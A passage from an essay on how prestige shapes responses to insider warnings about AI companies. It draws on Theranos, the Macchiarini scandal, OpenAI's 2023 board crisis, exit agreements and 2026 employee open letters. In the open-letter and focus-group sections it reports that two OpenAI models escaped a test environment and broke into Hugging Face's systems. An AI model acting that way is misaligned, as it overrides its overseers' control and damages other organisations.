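The press can be wary without investigating AI companies. The word "warn" appears in articles about chief executives who predict mass unemployment and in articles about former employees who allege broken safety rules. A newspaper can print many stories of the first kind without examining any test logs. Following one case from beginning to end helps show what happens when reporters do investigate.

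### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and promised quick, cheap and accurate lab tests using a drop of blood from a finger. The company began offering tests to the public in Walgreens pharmacies in fall 2013. It ran only 12 types of test on its own device, the Edison, according to *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), the appeals court opinion that upheld the fraud convictions of Holmes and the company's president, Sunny Balwani.

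Two Theranos employees in their early twenties noticed that something was wrong. Erika Cheung, a laboratory associate, stayed up until 3 a.m. trying to get quality controls to work, she recalled in KQED's *Theranos Whistleblower Erika Cheung Thinks Elizabeth Holmes Should Spend Years in Prison*. Tyler Shultz emailed Holmes on April 11, 2014, to say that the company had doctored research and ignored failed quality checks. Balwani replied by belittling his knowledge of mathematics and laboratory science, according to KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos* (2016). In 2014 Shultz also complained anonymously to New York officials who ran a testing programme in which Theranos took part (Longreads, 2016).

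Shultz had unusual access to the board because his grandfather, former Secretary of State George Shultz, was a director. Michigan Public's *Theranos whistleblower celebrated Elizabeth Holmes verdict by 'popping champagne'* (2022) reports that his grandfather did not believe him. Holmes had assured George Shultz that the company exceeded all regulatory standards. Cheung explained the problems to him over dinner but did not persuade him either. George Shultz had recruited many of the board's other famous members, such as Henry Kissinger, so their names added little independent support for the company.

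Most of the admiring press coverage of Theranos came after Balwani dismissed Shultz's email, so it can't explain why he did. In June 2014, Roger Parloff wrote in a *Fortune* cover story that Theranos offered 200 tests without a syringe. Holmes then appeared on the cover of "virtually every business magazine", according to Fortune (2015), which put her on its Businessperson of the Year list. Arkansas Business reported that Theranos included reprints of Parloff's story in its solicitation packets.

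In *How Theranos Misled Me*, Parloff (2015) later explained the error. The company's online menu listed 214 tests, and he assumed that all of them ran on its own device. He had heard that some customers still had blood drawn with a needle, and when he asked why, Holmes said it helped the company handle the volume of samples. He did not see how, asked again, and was told that the answer was a trade secret. He left these exchanges out of the article. The company had also shown him what looked like validation studies, but he lacked the expertise to assess them.

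Parloff concluded that Theranos had misled him intentionally, without quite lying, and that he should have pressed harder. The company replied, in *Letter to the Editor* (Buchanan and Task, 2015), that his new account was misleading. Parloff's account fits the idea that admiration makes reporters accept bad answers, as Madoff's examiners did. But he asked the right question, and he might have accepted the same excuse from an obscure company. He also describes no contact with a Theranos insider while researching the cover story, so this was not a case of a reporter rejecting an insider's warning.

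Fame then helped to expose the company. It led to a flattering profile of Holmes in *The New Yorker*, without which readers who knew the field would not have seen the company's claims. A pathologist who wrote a blog read the profile, doubted the claims and posted a sceptical item, which led to a tip for John Carreyrou of *The Wall Street Journal*. Carreyrou told Knowledge at Wharton that he had found the same profile odd because, after a decade of covering medicine, he did not believe that a 19-year-old with no medical training could invent such a technology.

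The first people to pass on the tip were weak sources. One of them, Richard Fuisz, had lost a patent dispute with Holmes. Carreyrou took the tip seriously mainly because Fuisz had been in contact with the company's former laboratory director, who had first-hand knowledge. Shultz and Cheung then corroborated the director's account, which Carreyrou called "absolutely critical". He also visited doctors' offices around Phoenix, where Theranos operated. One patient there had spent four hours in an emergency department and had two MRI scans because of an abnormal Theranos result, but later tests were normal (Vesely, in *‘Don’t believe the hype’*).

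Theranos fought back before the *Journal* published anything. Its lawyer, David Boies, threatened Carreyrou with lawsuits, according to The Ringer (2018). Jurors heard that a man waited in a car all day at Cheung's new workplace to deliver a letter from Boies accusing her of stealing trade secrets (Bloomberg News, *Elizabeth Holmes' lawyer pokes at whistle-blower, delicately*, 2021). Shultz said that private investigators followed him and that he and his family spent more than $400,000 on legal fees (KQED). Holmes asked Rupert Murdoch, who had invested in Theranos and whose company owned the *Journal*, to stop the investigation (POLITICO, *The fall of Theranos, with 'Bad Blood' author John Carreyrou*).

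The *Journal* published its story on October 15, 2015, 18 months after Shultz's email. It reported that Theranos was using its own device for only about 15 tests in December 2014. In response, the company in effect asked the public to weigh the standing of the two sides. It blamed "inexperienced and disgruntled former employees" and complained that Carreyrou should have spoken to the scientific and business leaders who had examined its technology.

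Parloff did not accept this. That day he published his questions to the company's general counsel in *Are the Wall Street Journal's allegations about Theranos true?* (Parloff, 2015). The counsel conceded that Theranos was then taking most samples with a needle. Holmes was unavailable to Parloff because she was at a Harvard Medical School board meeting, but she planned to record a television interview during its 30-minute break. Because she was famous, she could reply quickly to a national audience, and a reporter who had praised her had a reason to examine her reply closely.

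Cheung had meanwhile complained to federal regulators on a lawyer's advice, according to Fora's *'I've never experienced so much stress in a workplace'*. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees blood-testing laboratories, inspected Theranos without notice and finished the on-site work on November 20, 2015. It found that the laboratory's failings put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Regulators later banned Holmes from running a laboratory for two years, and Theranos had to retract or correct tens of thousands of results.

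Cheung's letter may not have been the only reason for the inspection. CMS called it a "recertification and complaint survey", which combines a routine check with a response to a complaint. Fortune (2016) reported that the previous inspection was in December 2013, and the agency normally inspects such laboratories every two years. Inspectors could still have used a complaint to decide where to look. In partial defence, Theranos pointed out that CMS had made no findings on some of the allegations in the press, such as cheating on proficiency tests.

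Prestige seems to have protected Theranos best from scrutiny by people who already had a stake in it, such as George Shultz. It did not stop the *Journal* or CMS from investigating, and it drew the attention of the readers who first became suspicious. Trade secrecy and legal threats probably delayed the story more than admiration did, and a rich company can use both even if nobody admires it. However, Theranos is well known because the warnings eventually succeeded, and the case would be missing from the record if prestige had silenced them completely.

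A reporter covering AI would also find it harder to check an insider's claims as Carreyrou did. A patient can repeat a blood test at another laboratory and compare the results. Outside testers can examine a released AI model, but they can't tell from its behaviour alone whether the company cut its pre-launch tests short. A reporter who took up the engineer's story would depend much more on documents and on colleagues willing to confirm it.

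### Are the warnings advertising?

Theranos employees Shultz and Cheung said that their employer's product did less than the company claimed. Many AI insiders warn that their employer's product may do too much. Unlike Shultz and Cheung, they can be accused of promoting the product, because a model dangerous enough to threaten humanity must be very powerful, and customers and investors pay for power.

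The historian of technology Lee Vinsel called this kind of criticism "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. He meant that some critics accept an industry's exaggerated claims about its products but replace the promised benefits with frightening harms. This gets the critics attention while confirming the industry's claims about how important its products are. Google's Sundar Pichai has called AI more profound than fire or electricity, which Lüders and colleagues note could be either a promise or a warning.

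In 2023 the columnist Brian Merchant similarly argued in the *Los Angeles Times* that talk of AI's terrifying power helped the companies selling it. He was writing largely about executives, who profit if the public overestimates their products. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher whose work Nielsen describes, argues that journalists' stories about extinction draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination. A reporter who accepts these arguments may also apply them to a former employee who talks about the same dangers, and treat the resignation as advertising.

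The charge that warnings are marketing is weaker when extended to insiders. They usually say both that the model is powerful, which could help to sell it, and that the company has been careless with it, which could lose the company customers, invite an inquiry or expose it to lawsuits. William Saunders's Senate testimony about weak security at OpenAI, for example, is unlikely to have helped the company's marketing.

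As with Markopolos and the reward, what an insider chooses to allege is a clue to their motive. Someone who wanted to advertise an AI model would describe what it can do and leave out the log of skipped tests. A former employee might still gain from the publicity, for example through a book deal or donors for a new organisation. Reporters should ask about such gains, as Carreyrou asked about Fuisz's grudge.

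A sincere warning can also increase sales, so Vinsel's critics and the people he criticises may both be right. But whether a warning increases sales doesn't affect whether it is true. The engineer says that the tests took five days instead of six weeks, and a reporter can look for the test dates without first deciding whether the model is as powerful as either side believes.

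## How prestige affects employees and managers inside the organisation

A reporter or official who follows up on the engineer's warning soon needs help from people who still work at the company. A colleague can confirm the dates of the tests or refuse to talk. A manager who heard the warning first can act on it, suppress it or retaliate against the engineer. Both chose to work at a famous laboratory and share in its prestige, so that prestige could affect them more than it affects any outsider.

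### Identification with an admired employer

Organisational psychologists have proposed that people who believe outsiders admire their employer come to identify with it, feeling its successes and failures as their own. They propose that this identification then makes people more willing to excuse or hide harm that benefits the employer.

The first link depends on what employees think outsiders believe, which *The Influence of Perceived External Prestige on Emotional Labor of Frontline Employees* distinguishes from what outsiders actually believe. An engineer whose friends all admire the laboratory may assume that everyone does, even if many people do not. In *Alumni and their alma mater*, Mael and Ashforth (1992) surveyed 297 former students of an all-male religious college and found that those who thought the college more prestigious identified with it more strongly. But alumni who already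 loved the college may have overrated its prestige, and they no longer depended on it as employees depend on an employer.

Umphress and Bingham (2011) introduced the term "unethical pro-organizational behavior" for unethical acts that employees intend to benefit their organisation. They proposed that identification with an organisation leads to such acts through "neutralization", in which people overlook the moral content of their actions. A colleague who hides the log of skipped tests might think about protecting the launch and not about deceiving the public. Researchers usually measure this behaviour with questionnaires, asking people, for example, whether they would withhold bad news about a product from customers to help their employer.

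*Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell, 2010) reports two field studies in which employees who identified strongly with their organisation were more likely to act unethically on its behalf if they also believed strongly in returning favours. The researchers suggested that these employees may expect the organisation to reward them later.

The average relationship between identifying with an organisation and behaving unethically on its behalf is weak. *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations* (Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi, 2023) pooled 31 samples with 8,861 participants and reported a correlation of 0.188, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.125 to 0.251. If both traits follow a bell curve and a company's staff are divided in half on each, about 56% of the strong identifiers would fall in the half more prone to this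 behaviour, compared with 44% of the weak identifiers.

If prestige acts only through identification, its effect must be even smaller. Even if perceived prestige and identification were correlated at 0.5, the implied correlation between prestige and unethical behaviour would be 0.5 × 0.188, or about 0.09. The split would then be roughly 53% to 47%.

Loyalty may not be the main motive. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024), another meta-analysis, compared traits and attitudes linked to helping others with those linked to self-interest. The average correlation with unethical behaviour meant to benefit the employer was 0.09 for the first group and 0.33 for the second. A colleague who hides the log may therefore be protecting a bonus or a promotion. Prestige could still contribute by making the company's shares and its name on a CV more valuable, but the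 colleague could care about either without admiring the company.

### Why loyal employees may speak up more

An employee who cares about a company also has a reason to stop it from making a serious mistake. According to the normative conflict model, which Jung and Choi (2025) use in *Voices of Loyal Members*, people who identify strongly with a group will dissent when they think the group is harming itself, even if dissenting is somewhat to their own disadvantage, while people who identify weakly are more likely to disengage.

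Jung and Choi surveyed 455 cadets at a military college in South Korea. Each cadet reported how strongly they identified with the college, and about two weeks later another cadet rated how often the first made suggestions or voiced disagreement. Cadets who identified more strongly with the college spoke up more, with a standardised effect of 0.28 after adjusting for their relationship with their commander and how well they felt the college supported them.

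Officers' ratings also seemed to depend on who was speaking up. Cadets who spoke up more received better performance ratings if they were strong identifiers, but speaking up made no detectable difference for weak identifiers. If managers at an AI company behave the same way, a disillusioned engineer may get less credit for a warning than a loyal colleague would. However, the college officially encouraged cadets to speak up, and the questions concerned suggestions for improvement, which are much safer to make than an accusation that an employer is endangering the public.

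*Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 studies of people's intentions to report wrongdoing. In ten of them, people more committed to their organisation were more willing to report, although another study found that people with moderate commitment were the most willing. In 16 studies, people who had more trust in the organisation and its managers were also more willing to report. Only two studies looked at the organisation's reputation, and both found that people had a stronger intention to report when the reputation was better.

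These studies are mostly about what people say they would do. More than half used an imaginary case, and only 30 of the 217 covered past events. People may find it easier to say they would report than to do it, because nobody can fire them for answering a questionnaire. In 15 studies, people were less willing to report when they expected to suffer for it, such as by losing money or their job.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because an employee can withhold bad news from customers and still raise it with a manager. The same loyal colleague might press the manager to repeat the skipped tests and refuse to speak to a reporter. In that case, prestige would keep warnings inside the company without reducing their number. It could also delay them, since Jung and Choi note that employees who identify strongly with their organisation may stay silent until a problem has become serious. That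 delay would be harmful if the problem concerned a model about to be released.

### Accusing someone powerful or well liked

An organisation's response to a warning depends on whom the warning is about. In *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (1995), Janet Near and Marcia Miceli argued that a report is more likely to end wrongdoing when the person making it is powerful relative to the wrongdoer. An organisation that relies on the wrongdoer will be reluctant to act. A star scientist who attracts money, recruits and publicity is hard to replace, so managers have a reason to keep that person even if they believe the accusation. Employees seem to anticipate this. Four of the studies that Nicholls and colleagues reviewed found that people were less willing to report a superior.

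Employees' personal opinions of a colleague can also affect how they respond to that colleague's misconduct. Robertson, Stefaniak and Curtis (2011) asked 181 auditors what they would do about another auditor's questionable conduct, and varied whether that auditor was likeable and good at the job. Likeability made a clear difference, while the effect of performance was only marginally significant. The auditors were most willing to act against someone who was both unlikeable and a poor performer. Either good quality seems to have given some protection, but having both made the auditors no more reluctant to act than having just one.

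Managers may also judge a warning by how it would affect them. *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats* (Hunton and Rose, 2011) is no longer usable as evidence that directors discount threatening accusations, though it is sometimes cited for this. The paper reported an experiment in which 83 members of audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's accounts, assessed an accusation that posed either a high or a low threat to their own reputations. The journal retracted it because James Hunton, who had generated the data, did not provide evidence that they were valid. According to Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015), his university had already found misconduct in two of his other papers.

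In a similar study without Hunton, *Chief Audit Executives’ Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations*, Guthrie, Norman and Rose (2012) gave 79 heads and deputy heads of internal audit a report of financial misconduct. In some versions, the wrongdoer had exploited serious weaknesses in the company's controls, which reflected badly on the auditors, while in others the wrongdoer had got around the controls. The auditors found the accusation less credible when it reflected badly on them, but assigned more resources to investigating it.

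A manager can therefore doubt a warning and still look into it. The auditors may have reasoned that weak controls would do more damage if the report was true. They also considered anonymous reports less credible than signed ones, so anonymity may protect an engineer from a powerful manager but make the warning less credible.

### Paolo Macchiarini at the Karolinska Institute

The Karolinska Institute in Stockholm is a medical university whose professors choose the winners of the Nobel Prize in medicine. In 2010 it recruited Paolo Macchiarini, a surgeon already known for transplanting windpipes. In 2011, at the affiliated Karolinska University Hospital, he implanted a plastic windpipe seeded with the patient's own stem cells, and news outlets around the world celebrated the operation as a breakthrough. Macchiarini gave artificial windpipes to three patients at the hospital, all of whom later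 died.

In 2014 four of the hospital's doctors compared Macchiarini's published papers with the patients' medical records. Some had treated the patients or co-written the papers. They complained to Anders Hamsten, the head of the institute, that the papers made the results look much better than they were. The institute then asked Bengt Gerdin, a retired professor of surgery from Uppsala University, to investigate. In May 2015 Gerdin concluded that Macchiarini had committed scientific misconduct.

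Hamsten rejected that conclusion in August, saying that some of the work fell short of the institute's standards but did not amount to misconduct. *The Lancet*, which had published the paper on the first operation, ran an editorial declaring Macchiarini not guilty. The doctors lost even though they had first-hand knowledge, records and the support of an independent expert, which is more than most insiders have.

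In January 2016 a Swedish television documentary showed what had happened to the patients. Hamsten resigned in February, and the institute dismissed Macchiarini in March. Two outside inquiries reported later that year. Kjell Asplund, who led the hospital inquiry, described a bandwagon effect, in which people trusted the project because respected colleagues already supported it. In Goldman's terms, many of those supporters were non-discriminating reflectors. Sten Heckscher, who led the institute inquiry, found that the institute had hired Macchiarini despite very negative references and had broken its own rules.

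Hamsten also faced a conflict of interest. By 2015 he had to judge a surgeon whom the institute had hired and defended, so a finding of misconduct would also have been an admission that the institute had failed. An obscure surgeon's employer could face the same conflict, but the institute had recruited Macchiarini partly to add to its reputation, which made the admission more damaging. The hospital, whose staff saw the patients, had already stopped the operations and let his contract there lapse in 2013. Seeing the results first-hand seems to have weakened the effect of his fame, as it did for the four doctors.

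The doctors described threats from managers and damage to their careers. In 2018 the institute's new head found Macchiarini and six co-authors responsible for misconduct, and one of the six was Karl-Henrik Grinnemo, who had helped to expose him. An insider who learned of a problem by working on it may share the blame for it, which could easily discourage an engineer who had signed off earlier tests from giving a warning.

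The criminal case took longer. In 2022 a district court gave Macchiarini a suspended sentence for causing bodily harm to one of three patients. In June 2023 an appeal court convicted him of gross assault against all three and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison.

### The revolt over Sam Altman's dismissal

OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive on a scale not seen at the Karolinska Institute. On Friday, November 17, 2023, the company's board dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By the following week, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned as chief executive within five days of his dismissal.

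About nine in ten employees signed the letter. Many expressed affection for Altman that weekend, so admiration for him may explain some of the signatures, but employees could also have signed for several other reasons.

One possible motive for signing was money. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have wiped out much of that value. Microsoft's offer reduced the risk of unemployment but did not guarantee employees what they would have received for their shares. If money was the main motive, employees with the most unsold shares should have signed first, and recent recruits should have hesitated. The total number of signatures doesn't show whether this happened.

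Employees who held no shares also had reason to fear for the company, since OpenAI had three chief executives in three days and customers were looking at its competitors. Not signing the letter became riskier as more people signed, because those who refused might be left behind after most of their colleagues had gone, or have to explain their decision to Altman if he returned. Some employees later told reporters that they had felt pressure from colleagues. The last few hundred signatures are therefore weaker evidence of what the signers thought than the first few.

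The board's silence made this worse. The employees who signed complained that the directors had given no written evidence for their accusation. Without any facts about Altman's conduct, staff had to rely on what they already thought of him, and most had watched him lead the company to extraordinary success. His prestige may have mattered a great deal, but only because the board gave staff so little evidence.

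Signing the letter that demanded Altman's return was weak evidence of admiration for him, as Ilya Sutskever's case shows. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the four directors who removed Altman. Three days later he signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. He is very unlikely to have lost his doubts about Altman in that time, but he could see that the company might break apart.

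Employees also did not knowingly reject a safety warning. The board had not presented Altman's dismissal as one, and a law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety. Two months later Helen Toner, a director who had voted for the dismissal, said in an interview that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. If employees had heard this in November, some might have refused to sign. Those with doubts instead saw nearly everyone around them publicly support Altman, and they must have expected to be nearly alone if they later complained about him.

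### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Former OpenAI employees also had a financial reason to stay quiet, separate from any effect of prestige. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it or disclose that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, risked losing shares they had already earned.

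Altman said he had not known about the threat to take back shares, was embarrassed by it and had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and had his signature on them. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements or take back their shares.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. He expected this to cost him shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Few people would accept that loss, and prestige indirectly makes it larger because investors pay more for shares in a celebrated company. Unlike identification with the company, this financial pressure also affects people who have come to despise their employer. Few former employees criticised OpenAI before May 2024, and an outsider could easily have thought they were satisfied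 with the company when they were legally restricted from criticising it.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. The signatories asked AI companies to stop using agreements that prevent criticism about risks, to set up a way to report concerns anonymously to directors, regulators and independent experts, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

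The four signers who then worked at OpenAI all stayed anonymous. Of the seven who gave their names, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked for an AI developer. Even after OpenAI had withdrawn its threat to former staff, the current employees who signed were unwilling to criticise it under their own names. They may have feared dismissal, hostility from colleagues who had backed Altman, or both.

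### The July 2026 letter

Two years later, Nanda signed another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed it on July 28, the day it was published. A copy of that day's list, which akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*, has 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the 1,134 signers, 867 gave their names.

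The signers warned that AI could soon take over AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing progress if necessary. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Their letter followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

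Signing this was not an act of defiance, because Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. It is also not an insider warning, because the signers did not accuse their employers of a particular failing. Still, nearly a quarter of the signers withheld their names. Some may have worried about how their managers would react, but others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers online.

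A letter from earlier in 2026 is better evidence that staff will oppose their employers. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on military use. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees urged Google and OpenAI not to give in to similar pressure, while both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

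| Letter | Signers | What they wanted | Position of their companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | More than 700 at OpenAI | Altman's return and a new board | The board had dismissed him; senior executives signed |
| "Right to Warn", June 2024 | 13, mostly current or former OpenAI staff | Freedom to warn about risks | OpenAI pointed to its existing reporting channels |
| Military AI, 2026 | Nearly 1,000 at Google and OpenAI | No loosening of limits on military use | Reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon |
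| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,134 on the first day | Tools to slow AI if necessary | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

Large numbers of staff at famous companies are clearly willing to speak in public, and in the military case they opposed a deal their employers wanted. But neither of the large 2026 letters required anyone to reveal a secret. Staff who object to a possible contract can argue from public news reports. "Right to Warn", by contrast, asked for protection for people who disclose what companies keep confidential, and only 13 people signed it.

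Signatures on the July letter also allow a rough comparison between companies. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes estimates that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind division. Anthropic also had a much better public reputation than OpenAI in the Axios Harris poll that May. Working for an admired company could make people bolder, but the figures could equally reflect employees following a chief executive who signed, or Anthropic attracting people who already worried about AI. The estimates rely on LinkedIn for employee numbers, and three companies are too few to separate these explanations.

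Signature counts are also a poor substitute for an anonymous survey. About 96% of employees at these companies did not sign on the first day. They may have disagreed, been afraid or never seen the letter. A useful survey would ask staff whether they had noticed a safety problem, whom they had told, and what happened next. Researchers would then compare the answers with how much each person admired their employer and how much money they had at stake.

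The signers' public comments come closer to the engineer's situation. Most of the 70 people who commented wrote about the industry or about rivalry between countries, but a few were more pointed. One Google employee wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics", and added that this made catastrophe much more likely. An Anthropic employee wrote that the pace of AI pressed companies to cut corners on safety. Both put their names to criticism that applied to their own employers, but neither described a specific test, product or decision. The engineer with the log would have to describe one, and would probably break a confidentiality agreement by doing so.

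## Whether the warner's own standing changes the response

If the engineer publishes the log anyway, people will judge the engineer as well as the company. They would probably take the same log more seriously if a celebrated scientist released it. Psychologists have tested versions of this idea since the 1930s by attributing the same words to different people.

### What a trusted name adds

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students in a Yale history course four short articles on current controversies. Some students saw an article attributed to a source that most of the class trusted, while others saw the same article attributed to a source that few trusted. In an earlier questionnaire, 94% of the class had rated the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as trustworthy, compared with 1% for the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

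The main analysis covers 61 students who gave their opinions before reading the articles, immediately after, and four weeks later. Each figure below is the percentage of cases in which a student moved towards the article's position minus the percentage in which a student moved away from it.

| Topic | Trusted source | Distrusted source | Change, trusted | Change, distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
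| Sale of antihistamines without prescription | Medical journal | Picture magazine | 22.6 | 13.3 |
| Whether an atomic submarine was practicable | Oppenheimer | *Pravda* | 36.0 | 0.0 |
| Blame for a steel shortage | Planning board's bulletin | Right-wing columnist | 22.9 | −3.8 |
| Future of cinemas | *Fortune* | Film gossip columnist | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| All four, immediately | | | 23.0 | 6.6 |
| All four, after four weeks | | | 12.3 | 14.0 |

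The trusted source had its largest advantage on the submarine question, a technical one that few history students could judge for themselves, and no advantage on the cinema question. Whether an AI company tested a model properly is more like the submarine question. But each comparison involved only about 60 readers, and Oppenheimer and *Pravda* were further apart in trustworthiness than any other pair. *Pravda* was also famous, so the experiment tested trust more than prestige.

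Students in a classroom study learned about as many facts from distrusted sources as from trusted ones, although the source's name affected what they believed. But the students had to read everything, whereas an unknown engineer first has to get people to read the warning. Famous names on internet standards proposals seemed to help mainly by attracting attention.

Four weeks later the gap had closed. Hovland and Weiss suggested that students remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with their sources, and so stopped rejecting the distrusted sources' claims. Psychologists call this delayed gain the sleeper effect. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, looked for it in seven replications with 656 people and did not find it, but found that trusted sources lost influence over time when people were unprepared to argue back. According to the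 encyclopedia entry *Sleeper Effects*, a 2004 research synthesis by Kumkale and Albarracín concluded that the delayed gain occurs under certain conditions, such as when people think hard about a message as they receive it.

If warnings about AI work the same way, a famous name will help most in the first few days, when reporters are deciding whether to cover them, and less in an inquiry that lasts a year. Officials may be an exception, because they see the name every time they open the file. Hovland and Weiss expected the gap to persist when something reminded people of the source, or when people associated a position very closely with one person.

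People also vary in how much they rely on the speaker. Chaiken (1980) describes a "heuristic" view of persuasion, in which people accept or reject a message because of cues such as the speaker's credibility rather than what the message says. A busy official is more likely to do this than one who has a month to study the log.

A credible speaker can be less persuasive than a less credible one. *Highly Credible Sources* (Dholakia and Sternthal, 1977) found that a less credible source produced more favourable attitudes when people inferred their attitudes from their own behaviour. For example, someone who signs a petition at a Nobel laureate's request can attribute the signature to the laureate's influence, while someone who signs it for an unknown engineer is more likely to conclude that they agree with it.

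### Arguing against one's own interest

A speaker without prestige can also earn trust by taking a position that seems to harm them. In a 1966 experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, a criminal had little success when he argued for more lenient courts, but he was about as persuasive as a respected official when he argued for tougher ones. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human*, which describes the experiment, and a psychology textbook published by Macmillan both explain that people put more trust in a speaker who appears to have nothing to gain.

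An engineer with no public reputation to risk could make a warning more credible by resigning or giving up shares. Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth when he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. Few people would give up that much money to tell a story they did not believe, so the sacrifice makes the warning stronger evidence. A famous scientist who gives a warning also takes a risk, because a false accusation could ruin a reputation that took decades to build.

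A warner who gives up a fortune or risks a reputation is probably honest, but may still be wrong. An engineer may have misread the log, and a laureate may never have seen it. The sacrifice also makes a warning more credible only to people who know about it.

A critic's interests can change after they leave a company. A former employee who criticises the company while holding its shares is arguing against their own interest. One who has given up the shares no longer has that reason to spare the company, and one who has joined a competitor has a reason to attack it. An official should therefore ask what the critic stands to gain or lose now, as well as what they gave up.

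### Experiments with messages about AI

Much of the recent research on AI warnings comes from people who want to know which messages will persuade the public. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, held in July and August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they follow a script.

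The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the new script had a "sizable persuasive effect", and that risks participants had dismissed as conjecture now seemed plausible.

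This is weak evidence that a real event persuades people better than famous names do, because the groups were small, Engagious gives no participant numbers, and the message changed along with the messenger. The August script also included an acknowledgement that the danger sounded like science fiction, and a complaint that AI was dehumanising in place of the claim that it made people dumber. A fair test of the names would keep the incident in both scripts and change only who described it.

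The companies' prestige also doesn't easily explain the split between liberals and conservatives. In the Axios Harris poll that May, Republicans had rated OpenAI more highly than Democrats did. Conservatives could respect a company and still doubt its chief executive's predictions, or suspect that the warnings were an argument for more government.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a poll by the research group AI Impacts, points in a similar direction but is even weaker evidence. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, then read one of eleven arguments and estimated it again. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising their estimates.

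However, only about 45 people saw each argument, and AI Impacts calls the poll "scrappy". Participants found a control argument, that AI might contribute a lot to music production, the third most compelling. The expert argument may also have lowered estimates by accident, because it mentioned a 5% chance of extinction as an example of what experts believe. Participants' estimates averaged 24%, so some may have lowered theirs to match.

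*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme, while jobs and children were the most effective. It also reports little strong evidence that well-publicised warnings by authority figures increased public interest in regulating AI. Web searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news stories about AI and suicide appeared in August 2025. But searches are a poor measure of what officials think, and the message test did not vary who delivered the messages.

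Two larger experiments did randomly vary the source, although neither concerned a safety warning. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed some of their 2,142 American participants a short text about AI's effects on the environment, while a control group saw no text. The text was either positive or negative, and came from either a scientist or a news outlet. Participants then rated AI's likely environmental impact from −100 to 100.

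| Text | Change if from a scientist | Change if from a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content mattered a great deal, but the source made a clear difference to only one outcome, people's interest in an AI-enabled fridge. This is surprising, because people usually trust scientists much more than journalists. Nature's *The surprising truth about trust in science* (2026) cites a 28-country survey in which 76% of respondents trusted scientists and 54% trusted journalists. But the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientific authority. Neither source was a celebrity or accused anyone.

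*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a similar result from 1,601 people who read arguments about public policy. Telling them that an AI rather than a human expert had written the argument did not make it less persuasive. But the arguments cited expert sources and quoted an expert by name, so readers may have trusted those experts and largely ignored the stated author. An unknown engineer might similarly make up for a lack of prestige by attaching the log and an assessment from a respected specialist.

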